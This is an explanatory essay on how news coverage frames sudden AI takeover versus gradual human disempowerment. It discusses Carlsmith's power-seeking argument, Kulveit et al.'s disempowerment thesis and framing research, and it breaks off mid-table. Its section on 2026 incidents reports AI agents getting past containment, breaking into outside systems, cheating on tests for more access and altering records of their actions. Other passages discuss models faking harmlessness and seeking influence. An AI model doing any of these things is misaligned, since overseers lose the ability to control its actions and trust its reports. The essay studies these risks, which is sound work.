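# How News Coverage Frames Catastrophic and Gradual Views of Advanced AI Risk

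## What are the two views, and what does it mean for the news to frame them?

Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how it would harm humanity. On the catastrophic view, AI systems could overpower people in a decisive event or a short series of events. On the gradual view, AI will displace people step by step. Some proponents of the gradual view think this process could end in a permanent loss of control, while others foresee only economic and social harm. When journalists report on these views, they choose which danger to stress and where to put the blame, and communication scholars call the result a frame.

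Two imagined futures show the difference. Suppose in the early 2030s a company builds an AI system that outperforms its own scientists, and has it design a successor. The system passes every safety test. Its goals differ from the ones the company intended, but nobody notices because it behaves well as long as people can switch it off. Then, over one week, it copies itself to data centres on other continents, locks the operators out of power grids and military networks, and defeats every attempt to shut it down.

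Now suppose that no AI system ever disobeys anyone. An insurer hands its claims work to AI because its competitors have done so, and hospitals, banks and the tax office follow. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. Governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits, so they have less reason to care what citizens earn or want. Elections still take place, but by 2060 software makes most of the important decisions, too many and too fast for anyone to check. Parliament could no longer reverse the arrangement even if it wanted to, and it would be hard to say when people lost control.

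The story of the runaway research system describes a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. The story of the insurer and the tax office describes gradual disempowerment, in which humans permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which contrasts this process with the abrupt scenarios that AI safety researchers more commonly discuss.

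### Superintelligence, misalignment and existential risk

Takeover scenarios usually involve an AI that is both superintelligent and misaligned. A superintelligent AI far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and a misaligned AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. In an early example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

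Gradual disempowerment requires neither ingredient. In the insurer example, every AI system may do exactly what its owner wants. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word "alignment" to economies and states, meaning how well they satisfy what humans want. They argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to keep society as a whole aligned in this sense.

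Both futures still count as existential risks. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is only one way to meet that definition. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists others, including a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, and a pandemic or nuclear war after which the survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild. In ordinary usage, though, people often say "existential risk" when they mean extinction. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives several examples. This habit damages the gradual view more, because a takeover is easy to picture as extinction,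 whereas people could live through gradual disempowerment in some comfort and still lose their future.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The best-known academic version of the contrast comes from Atoosa Kasirzadeh's philosophy paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In her *decisive* hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events lead to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In her *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

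The two views differ in where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how it develops. In the decisive case, it starts with a single superintelligence that can reach every part of a connected world, and each gain in its power makes the next easier. In the accumulative case, many different AI systems cause local disruptions that spread along particular connections, such as from financial markets to politics. There are partial recoveries along the way, but the world becomes more fragile overall.

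Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord for the clearest statement of the decisive position. Ord takes catastrophe in its usual sense of a single decisive event and writes that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". His position is broader than that sentence suggests. Convergence Analysis collects passages from his book *The Precipice* (2020) in which he allows for disasters whose effects arrive long after the point of no return, with climate change as his example. He also counts irrevocably giving up further technological progress as an existential catastrophe, although nothing would visibly break that day. A decisive moment in Ord's sense could therefore pass unnoticed, and would make a poor news event.

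Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, also complicates the contrast, because years of gradual damage end in a fast collapse. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments of all kinds practise mass surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and states that might once have coordinated a response no longer can. Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline that needs no such trigger, in which people lose influence until they cannot get it back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a risk taxonomy, puts both ideas under "gradual loss of control". It defines the category by a critical event that sets off a catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh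 does, but its example is an economy in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford to live. "Gradual" thus covers at least two different stories, and a reporter who has read only one of the papers could easily misdescribe the other.

### How fast, and how bad

Much of the confusion about these views comes from not separating how fast the harm arrives from how bad the end state is. In 2002, Bostrom classified risks by both. On severity, he distinguished "endurable" risks, which the victims can recover from or learn to cope with, from "terminal" ones. On speed, he distinguished "bangs", relatively sudden disasters that cause extinction, from "whimpers", in which a civilisation more advanced than ours drifts gradually but irrevocably away from everything worth having. He listed badly programmed superintelligence as a bang. Combining speed (sudden or gradual) with severity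 (endurable or terminal) gives four cases.

| | People can recover | People cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm arrives suddenly** | A serious accident, such as faulty AI trading software that crashes the markets for a week | Takeover |
| **Harm arrives by degrees** | Job displacement that new work, retraining or redistribution eventually repairs | Gradual disempowerment |

A news report that sets "killer AI" against "AI taking jobs" compares the top right of this table with the bottom left. Readers learn from it that AI risks are fatal if they arrive fast and survivable if they arrive slowly, and the report leaves out gradual disempowerment.

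Real events are hard to sort into the table. Greaves points out that people who had just watched a regime take over the world could not be certain that its rule was permanent, and so could not be certain that they had witnessed an existential catastrophe. The difficulty is worse in the bottom row, because recoverable job displacement and gradual disempowerment begin in the same way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lays out a pathway in which the displacement of human labour is a step towards losing control. A journalist who covers a round of layoffs cannot tell from the layoffs alone which box they belong in, because that depends on whether people keep the power to change course later.

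Gradual change can still be severe. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gentler and a harsher version of their economic scenario. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps through investments or a universal basic income, but have less and less control over what the economy does, and excellent growth figures make the change hard to see. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many humans cannot meet basic needs, even though the economy is rich on paper. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in extinction. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech researcher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that both they and Kasirzadeh picture a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, but his objection is about how likely the scenarios are, not how severe they would be.

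"Gradual" describes how the harm builds up, not when it begins. A slow process that has already started could do serious damage before a sudden one begins. Kulveit and colleagues expect some of the effects to appear before the technology does. Once a task looks like a candidate for automation, firms and students have less reason to invest in learning it, which makes automation more likely.

Two other views also compete for news coverage. The present-harms view is that attention should go to the damage AI already does, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. The normal-technology view is that AI is powerful but will spread slowly and stay governable, as earlier technologies did. These positions overlap, and Kasirzadeh treats manipulation, surveillance and other present harms as problems that could build into an existential catastrophe.

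### What a frame does

As Jedlička argues, people's responses to AI will depend partly on what it does and partly on how they interpret it. Much of that interpretation reaches them through the media. The standard account of how a news text guides interpretation is *Framing* (1993), by the communication scholar Robert Entman. He wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). A frame can define a problem, name its causes, pass a moral judgement and propose a remedy. Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war, which picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

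The invented headline "Scientists call for halt to reckless AI race that could end human control" performs all four functions in 13 words.

- **Problem:** humans could lose control.
- **Cause:** a race, and so by implication the companies or countries that are running it.
- **Judgement:** the racers are reckless.
- **Remedy:** a halt.

Suppose an editor short of space cuts this to "AI could escape human control, scientists warn". The shorter headline keeps the problem but drops the racers, the verdict on them and the proposed halt, leaving AI as the only party that does anything. It is still a frame by Entman's account, which doesn't require all four functions. The new verb also changes the story, because "escape" fits only the runaway research system, while "cost humans control" fits either of the futures imagined above. If the editor had written "Humans could hand control to AI, scientists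 warn", readers would have pictured something closer to the insurer and the tax office.

A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman's evidence was an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the description said that 200 people would be saved, 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% chose it when the description said that 400 people would die. Even so, Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to what they read.

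Framing differs from agenda-setting, in which the amount and prominence of coverage affect how important audiences think a subject is. *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) describes agenda-setting as affecting whether we think about an issue, and framing as affecting how we think about it. For example, tripling the number of articles on AI extinction in a month is a matter of agenda-setting, while blaming the software in those articles rather than the firms that built it is framing. Some scholars treat framing as a finer-grained kind of agenda-setting, but Scheufele and Tewksbury resist this view.

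They also warn against stretching the concept of framing. In the disease experiment only the wording changed, whereas a story about financial risks and a story about social consequences contain different information, so people who react differently to them may be reacting to the facts. The same applies to AI, because an article about takeover and an article about gradual disempowerment make different claims about the world. Some of the apparent competition between the two frames is therefore competition over which danger gets covered at all. Entman's broader definition, which includes selection as well as salience, can cover both the choice of danger and the way it is presented.

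News coverage can also frame either view episodically or thematically. The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares episodic news to a telephoto lens, trained on a single case or event, and thematic news to a wide-angle lens that takes in the larger trend. The terms come from the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who found that most coverage of public issues is episodic. The catastrophic view loosely matches episodic coverage, such as a story about an AI system that breaks out of a test environment, and the gradual view loosely matches thematic coverage, such as a story about the falling share of national income going to wages. But a feature on a decade of weakening safety rules would treat takeover thematically, and a profile of one illustrator who lost her clients to an image generator would treat job displacement as an episode.

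The choice of lens may also affect whom readers hold responsible. Iyengar (1996) argued in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that television's reliance on episodes leads viewers to attribute national problems to individuals and overlook what governments did or failed to do. His examples were poverty and terrorism, so the result may not apply to AI. If it does, readers of the illustrator's profile would be more likely to ask why she had not retrained than what the government had done about automation.

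## Why do some researchers expect advanced AI to overpower humanity?

The runaway research system imagined above does not hate people, and researchers who hold the catastrophic view mostly expect harm as a side effect. They expect an AI system to pursue some goal, find people in its way, and be capable enough to push them aside. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, states this reasoning most carefully. Carlsmith also gives the objections and is unsure about much of the argument.

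### The steps of the argument

These researchers think AI can exceed human ability because the brain has physical limits. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the clock in a modern processor runs roughly ten million times faster. Engineers can also copy a program, which nobody can do with a gifted scientist. Much of the disagreement is about timing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects superintelligence within one to ten years, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that AI would need years, if not decades, even to match the full range of human skills.

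Progress might then speed up. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The British mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Good (1966) thought that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He was in favor of building such a machine, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Carlsmith puts less weight on the explosion. A system that improves itself still needs computing power, data and experiments that take time, and he thinks people could lose control even if progress were gradual.

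Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind and could be a threat. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that plays chess to lose. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at losing, but this does not give it the goal of winning. Carlsmith also notes that Bostrom's thesis concerns only what is possible, and that intelligence and decent goals could still tend to go together in practice. He first heard this qualification from the philosopher David Chalmers.

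Bostrom also argued that very different goals give a system the same reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. A program built only to schedule deliveries can't schedule any after its operators switch it off, and it could schedule more with extra money, computers and access. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith limits the claim to systems that make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He argues that a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

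Developers could avoid all this by giving the system the right goals, but current methods don't let them specify those goals directly. They search for a system whose behaviour scores well on some measure, and they get whatever goals produce that behaviour. Suppose they penalise a system every time they catch it lying. As Carlsmith points out, it may learn not to lie, or only to avoid lies that people would detect. Test results could look the same in both cases.

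Finally, a far more capable system would win a conflict with humans. Proponents often mention chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans, a cleverer species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans turned out, while people will shape the AI they build. He adds that a system could be better than humans without being able to do anything it wanted. If it sought power, it would face governments, companies and security staff with AI tools of their own. But he notes that it might have advantages in hacking, persuasion, earning money and coordinating thousands of copies of itself.

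Carlsmith also allows for many AI systems that compete with one another but together leave humans with no power, just as humans collectively dominate chimpanzees without any one person ruling them. Such a takeover could last years, which makes it closer to the gradual view than the one-week version imagined above. But unlike the gradual view, Carlsmith's scenario involves systems that seek power against their makers' intentions.

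### What the 2025 book and AI 2027 add

Carlsmith treats several of these steps as open questions, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider them nearly settled. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes two claims that strengthen the argument.

One claim is that training will almost never produce goals that suit us. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Nobody who studied natural selection in advance could easily have predicted that humans would come to love ice cream. They argue that a mature AI's preferences will likewise be nearly impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The other claim is that people get only one try. Developers can test and fix an AI system while it is weak, but once it is strong enough to kill everyone, a failure is fatal. Methods they could test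 only on weak systems therefore have to work on a strong one the first time.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute both claims in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the matter, because they founded the AI company Mechanize and its critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They argue that evolution can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while training directly adjusts every parameter of a neural network. They think training is more like upbringing. For example, someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

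Barnett and colleagues question the idea that humanity gets only a single try, because they doubt there will be a sharp line between AI that can't overpower humanity and AI that can. They note that nobody could easily switch off Microsoft, yet Microsoft can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where people could notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a parable about enslaved dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown, however quickly they grew. Carlsmith gives a better reason to distrust the middle range. More capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so visible failures could become rarer while the underlying problem remained.

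*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, adds a timeline and motives. An American company automates its own AI research and, because of rivalry with China, continues after its staff find signs of misalignment. In one of two endings, the resulting AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control, and a very small group of people commands superintelligence. Kokotajlo told his followers in September 2026 that this second outcome would be "the most intense concentration of power in human history".

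The rivalry fills a gap in the argument by explaining why sensible people might deploy a system they distrusted. But El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects that the book and the scenario both rest on the old chain of reasoning from Good and Bostrom. The objection is fair, because neither work supplies a separate line of evidence. A story with specific dates also makes that reasoning easier to picture, but every added detail makes that exact story less likely.

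### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would come true by 2070 if all the earlier ones did, then multiplied the probabilities.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
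| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

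The result is about 5%. The two 40% estimates lower it the most. On the third premise, Carlsmith expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems and the threat of lawsuits and regulation to make companies wary. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of ending human control.

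Changing the probability of one premise changes the total in proportion. A reader persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares might raise the third figure from 40% to 80%, which would double the total to 10.3%. Another reader, who thinks a trillion-dollar disaster would frighten governments into acting, might cut the fifth figure from 40% to 10%, which would lower the total to 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values for every premise, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he revised it to more than 10%.

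He also warned that the method could have skewed his estimate. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so multiplying more premises tends to give a lower total, though he got roughly 5% again from a version with only three. The later premises may also seem less likely than they should because it is hard to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. And a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, so the product is a lower bound. But most of the people he discussed the subject with were colleagues and friends who already worried about it, which may have pushed his estimate up.

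Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. He now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). That same week, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

Other forecasts vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites nine expert forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% probability that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study of 89 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and other experts put the probability of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that such predictions are guesses, and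 in her book she takes the spread as a sign that forecasters are clueless. Some of the spread arises because the forecasts have different end dates and count different events. Carlsmith's figure, for example, includes futures in which everybody survives but nobody has any power. These differences probably don't explain all of the eightyfold gap.

### The break-ins of 2026

Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that "warning shots", meaning early failures in weaker systems, might alert people in time. Many proponents think one came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model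 with reduced safeguards, and describes the models' actions as misaligned with their tasks.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. They had first attacked OpenAI's systems to cheat on tests or get more internet access, and several models tried to delete or alter the records of their actions. OpenAI could have stopped the attack earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

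Anthropic found milder cases when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. It reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional network, and Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In September, after adding a fourth case, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases and agreed to let METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigate them independently. The assessment leaves out a further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that incident had deliberately given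 Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that it took unauthorised actions online.

The OpenAI case is the stronger evidence for the takeover argument because it shows instrumental convergence on a small scale. Nobody asked the models to gain extra access or alter records, but they sought to do both while trying to score well on a test. In Anthropic's cases, the task was to break in, and the models' fault was continuing despite signs that the target was real. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's caution against drawing conclusions from isolated incidents. Anthropic conceded, though, that a model that realized the target was real and stopped unprompted had been the exception.

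None of these reports describes an AI with a lasting goal of its own, let alone a plan to gain power over people. The models were doing hacking exercises with some of their safeguards off, and the harm was far less than Carlsmith's trillion dollars. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

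Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the picture of rogue agents escaping from cages. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), she blames the people who failed to build safe conditions for testing. She is right about the conditions, and the alert of 27 June supports her. But even when a company runs a careless test, its models can do things in it that nobody asked for. The alert also supports Carlsmith's warning that recognising a problem is different from solving it, because the staff on call saw the activity and let it continue.

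### RAND's test of extinction

Carlsmith's chain ends with humans losing control, but many people go further and publicly warn that everyone will die. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute best known for work on nuclear strategy, examined that stronger claim in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

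Vermeer's team thinks some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, because humans are too numerous and too widely scattered. The team found disease harder to rule out as a cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species, but the team thinks a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. The AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles, but large-scale production of much stronger greenhouse gases might leave none, if nobody detected and stopped it.

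The hypothesis held in only one of the three cases, and Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help it, hide its purpose, and be able to keep going without people.

RAND and the proponents disagree about the first item on that list. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares says that an AI with no concern for humans, and almost any goal that more computers would help it achieve, would by default remake the world into one where we can't live. He doesn't expect an AI to set out to exterminate anyone. Humans would die as a result of its actions, much as other species die when people clear a forest. RAND's three routes don't cover that possibility,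 which is much harder to analyse than a count of warheads.

A reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects instead that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. RAND's hypothetical plague kills 99.99% of people and still falls short of its threshold. An AI that had gained control could bring about extinction later, by any means and at any speed. The reply shows that RAND's threshold is too high for judging the risk of a takeover, but it does little to show that a takeover is likely. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands when the Dutch surrendered, and the dispute is over how an AI would acquire an equivalent force.

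The experts whom Scripps News quotes question that point. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says that designs for chemical weapons are openly available, but the weapons are rare because governments police the materials. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. Larsen answers that an AI could trick a human into doing the physical work. Soares answers that the obstacles to seizing existing weapons hardly matter, because he is worried about an AI that could start with almost nothing and develop its own weapons. Xing calls this "handwaving" and considers it useless as a basis for legislation.

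### Prophecy or forecast?

The most serious objection, which follows from the exchange between Xing and Soares, is that no practical obstacle could ever count against the theory if the reply is always that a superintelligence would find a way round it. Khlaaf told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof so that they don't turn into religious arguments. The Los Angeles Times reports Vermeer's view that extinction forecasts pass for quantitative estimates but are better understood as prophecies, because each one depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. Even Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger in September 2026, has admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*.

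Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers no theory that makes predictions about existing AI systems. They ask for such a theory, not for an actual hostile superintelligence. The book treats friendly behaviour as weak evidence that an AI is friendly, since an AI that had only learned to act friendly would look the same. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits may be planning to poison the office.

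Proponents can argue that some of the dangerous behaviour wouldn't appear in weak systems. For example, an AI has no reason to fake obedience until it understands that it is being tested. One commenter on the essay argued that the logic of such a case can be sound before any experiment is possible. This is reasonable, but it also protects the theory from being disproved. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite evidence, including models that cheated on coding tasks and models that resorted to blackmail in experiments. Barnett and colleagues answer that cheating and blackmail are familiar human vices, and so are poor evidence of alien motives.

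The July break-in, which came eight months after Barnett and colleagues' essay, did not settle the dispute because both sides can explain it. Proponents note that the agents gained access and hid their tracks, as a power-seeking system would. But agents that break into computers to cheat on a test also fit the description of reward hacking, in which a system exploits the way its work is scored, and the essay had listed that among the plausible risks. It would favor the proponents' account if models began to seek access that did nothing for their current task, and Barnett and colleagues' account if better training made such incidents disappear even as capabilities grew.

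Breaking the argument into smaller claims makes it easier to test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks down Carlsmith's premises this way. One of the resulting claims is that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which researchers can check on existing models. The later steps of the argument are harder to test. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project feared in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. They could do this because they had a theory of nuclear reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goals an AI system will acquire or how much power it could gain, which weakens confident reassurance as much as confident predictions of doom.

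Carlsmith is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he defends his numbers. He thinks people can do better than "brute agnosticism", and that whatever they decide about AI is a bet on the future even if they refuse to state the odds. Vermeer agrees that extinction by AI is not an absurd idea and supports AI safety research, but he opposes halting development because it would give up large benefits to avoid a catastrophe he considers highly uncertain.

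## Why do others expect people to lose control by degrees?

Paul Christiano, who now fears an irreversible loss of control very soon, described a slower kind of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). The piece offers two alternatives to the stereotyped AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Christiano thought failure would probably not look like that, and he called his own scenarios a "whimper" and a "bang", the words Bostrom had used in 2002.

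### Christiano's whimper and bang

The argument for a gradual loss of control depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it improves persuasion much more than that kind of help. *What failure looks like* applies this argument to institutions. A police force can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and with powerful AI it might eventually lower the reported figure by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Companies might raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

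For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the system grew more complex, they would need AI to fix it, and that AI would also be pursuing an easily measured target. A country that sharply slowed its adoption of AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people really would be getting richer, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano doubts there would be any single point when everyone agreed there was a problem.

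Christiano's "bang" scenario starts in the same world. Training tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that perform well. A system that sought influence for its own ends would also perform well, because good performance is a way to gain influence. If developers respond by favouring systems that seem harmless, they also reward systems that only pretend to be. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He saw some hope in the fact that training changes systems gradually, so developers might end up with well-behaved systems before any were sophisticated enough to pretend. If influence-seeking systems did spread, they would stay useful until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack put society under strain. Then some automated systems would fail, their failures would set off others, and the influence-seekers would stop cooperating because they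 no longer gained from it. People could also lose control without any visible disaster. For example, military leaders might give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignored it.

That ending is a takeover, so Christiano's post belongs partly to the catastrophic view. He also wrote that if AI progressed fast enough, his expectations would move closer to the stereotype. Even in his "whimper" scenario, AI systems deceive people in order to meet their targets. Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a loss of control that doesn't require deception.

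### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people have explicit levers, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without people. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. They think this dependence matters more than the explicit levers, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. AI that did the same jobs better and more cheaply would end the dependence. It would also weaken the levers, since workers can't put pressure on an employer by striking if the employer doesn't need them.

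In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. These figures are connected because people buy things like coffee with money they earned by doing something somebody else wanted. If machines did the work, money would stop going mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

People could lose control gradually without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers also have to obey minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for their human staff, and few similar requirements apply to software. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and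 Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. If that model is right, a decade of rising wages would be little reassurance that wages won't collapse later.

The paper treats ideas and customs as things that compete to spread from person to person. Some, such as recipes, help the people who adopt them, and others harm them. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them, which has limited the damage. AI systems that create, recommend and consume culture could remove this limit, because a harmful idea could then spread without human followers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text ended up in training data. Models from other companies could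 later slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence that people are losing control. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to suppress it, so people seem to be correcting the problem.

The argument about the state draws more on history. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse an order. AI could provide revenue, administration and policing instead of people. With good enough surveillance, a government could also stop protests before they grew, removing revolution as a last resort.

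Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those of "rentier states", countries that live mainly on oil revenue or similar income. These governments can use oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. They also need little tax from their citizens, who take less part in politics as a result. Such income does not have to end popular control, since Norway was a well-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. But the comparison is inexact, because every oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, and a state run by AI might not.

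### A worked example: richer citizens with less leverage

Suppose a country taxes all income at 40%, and a small group of owners holds all the capital. AI then doubles the country's output while replacing most paid work. The figures below are invented, and the amounts are in billions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National output | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Income from capital (mostly AI in the second column) | 400 | 1,800 |
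| Tax revenue | 400 | 800 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Workers' pay after tax | 360 | 120 |
| Benefits from the state | 140 | 530 |
| Citizens' total income | 500 | 650 |

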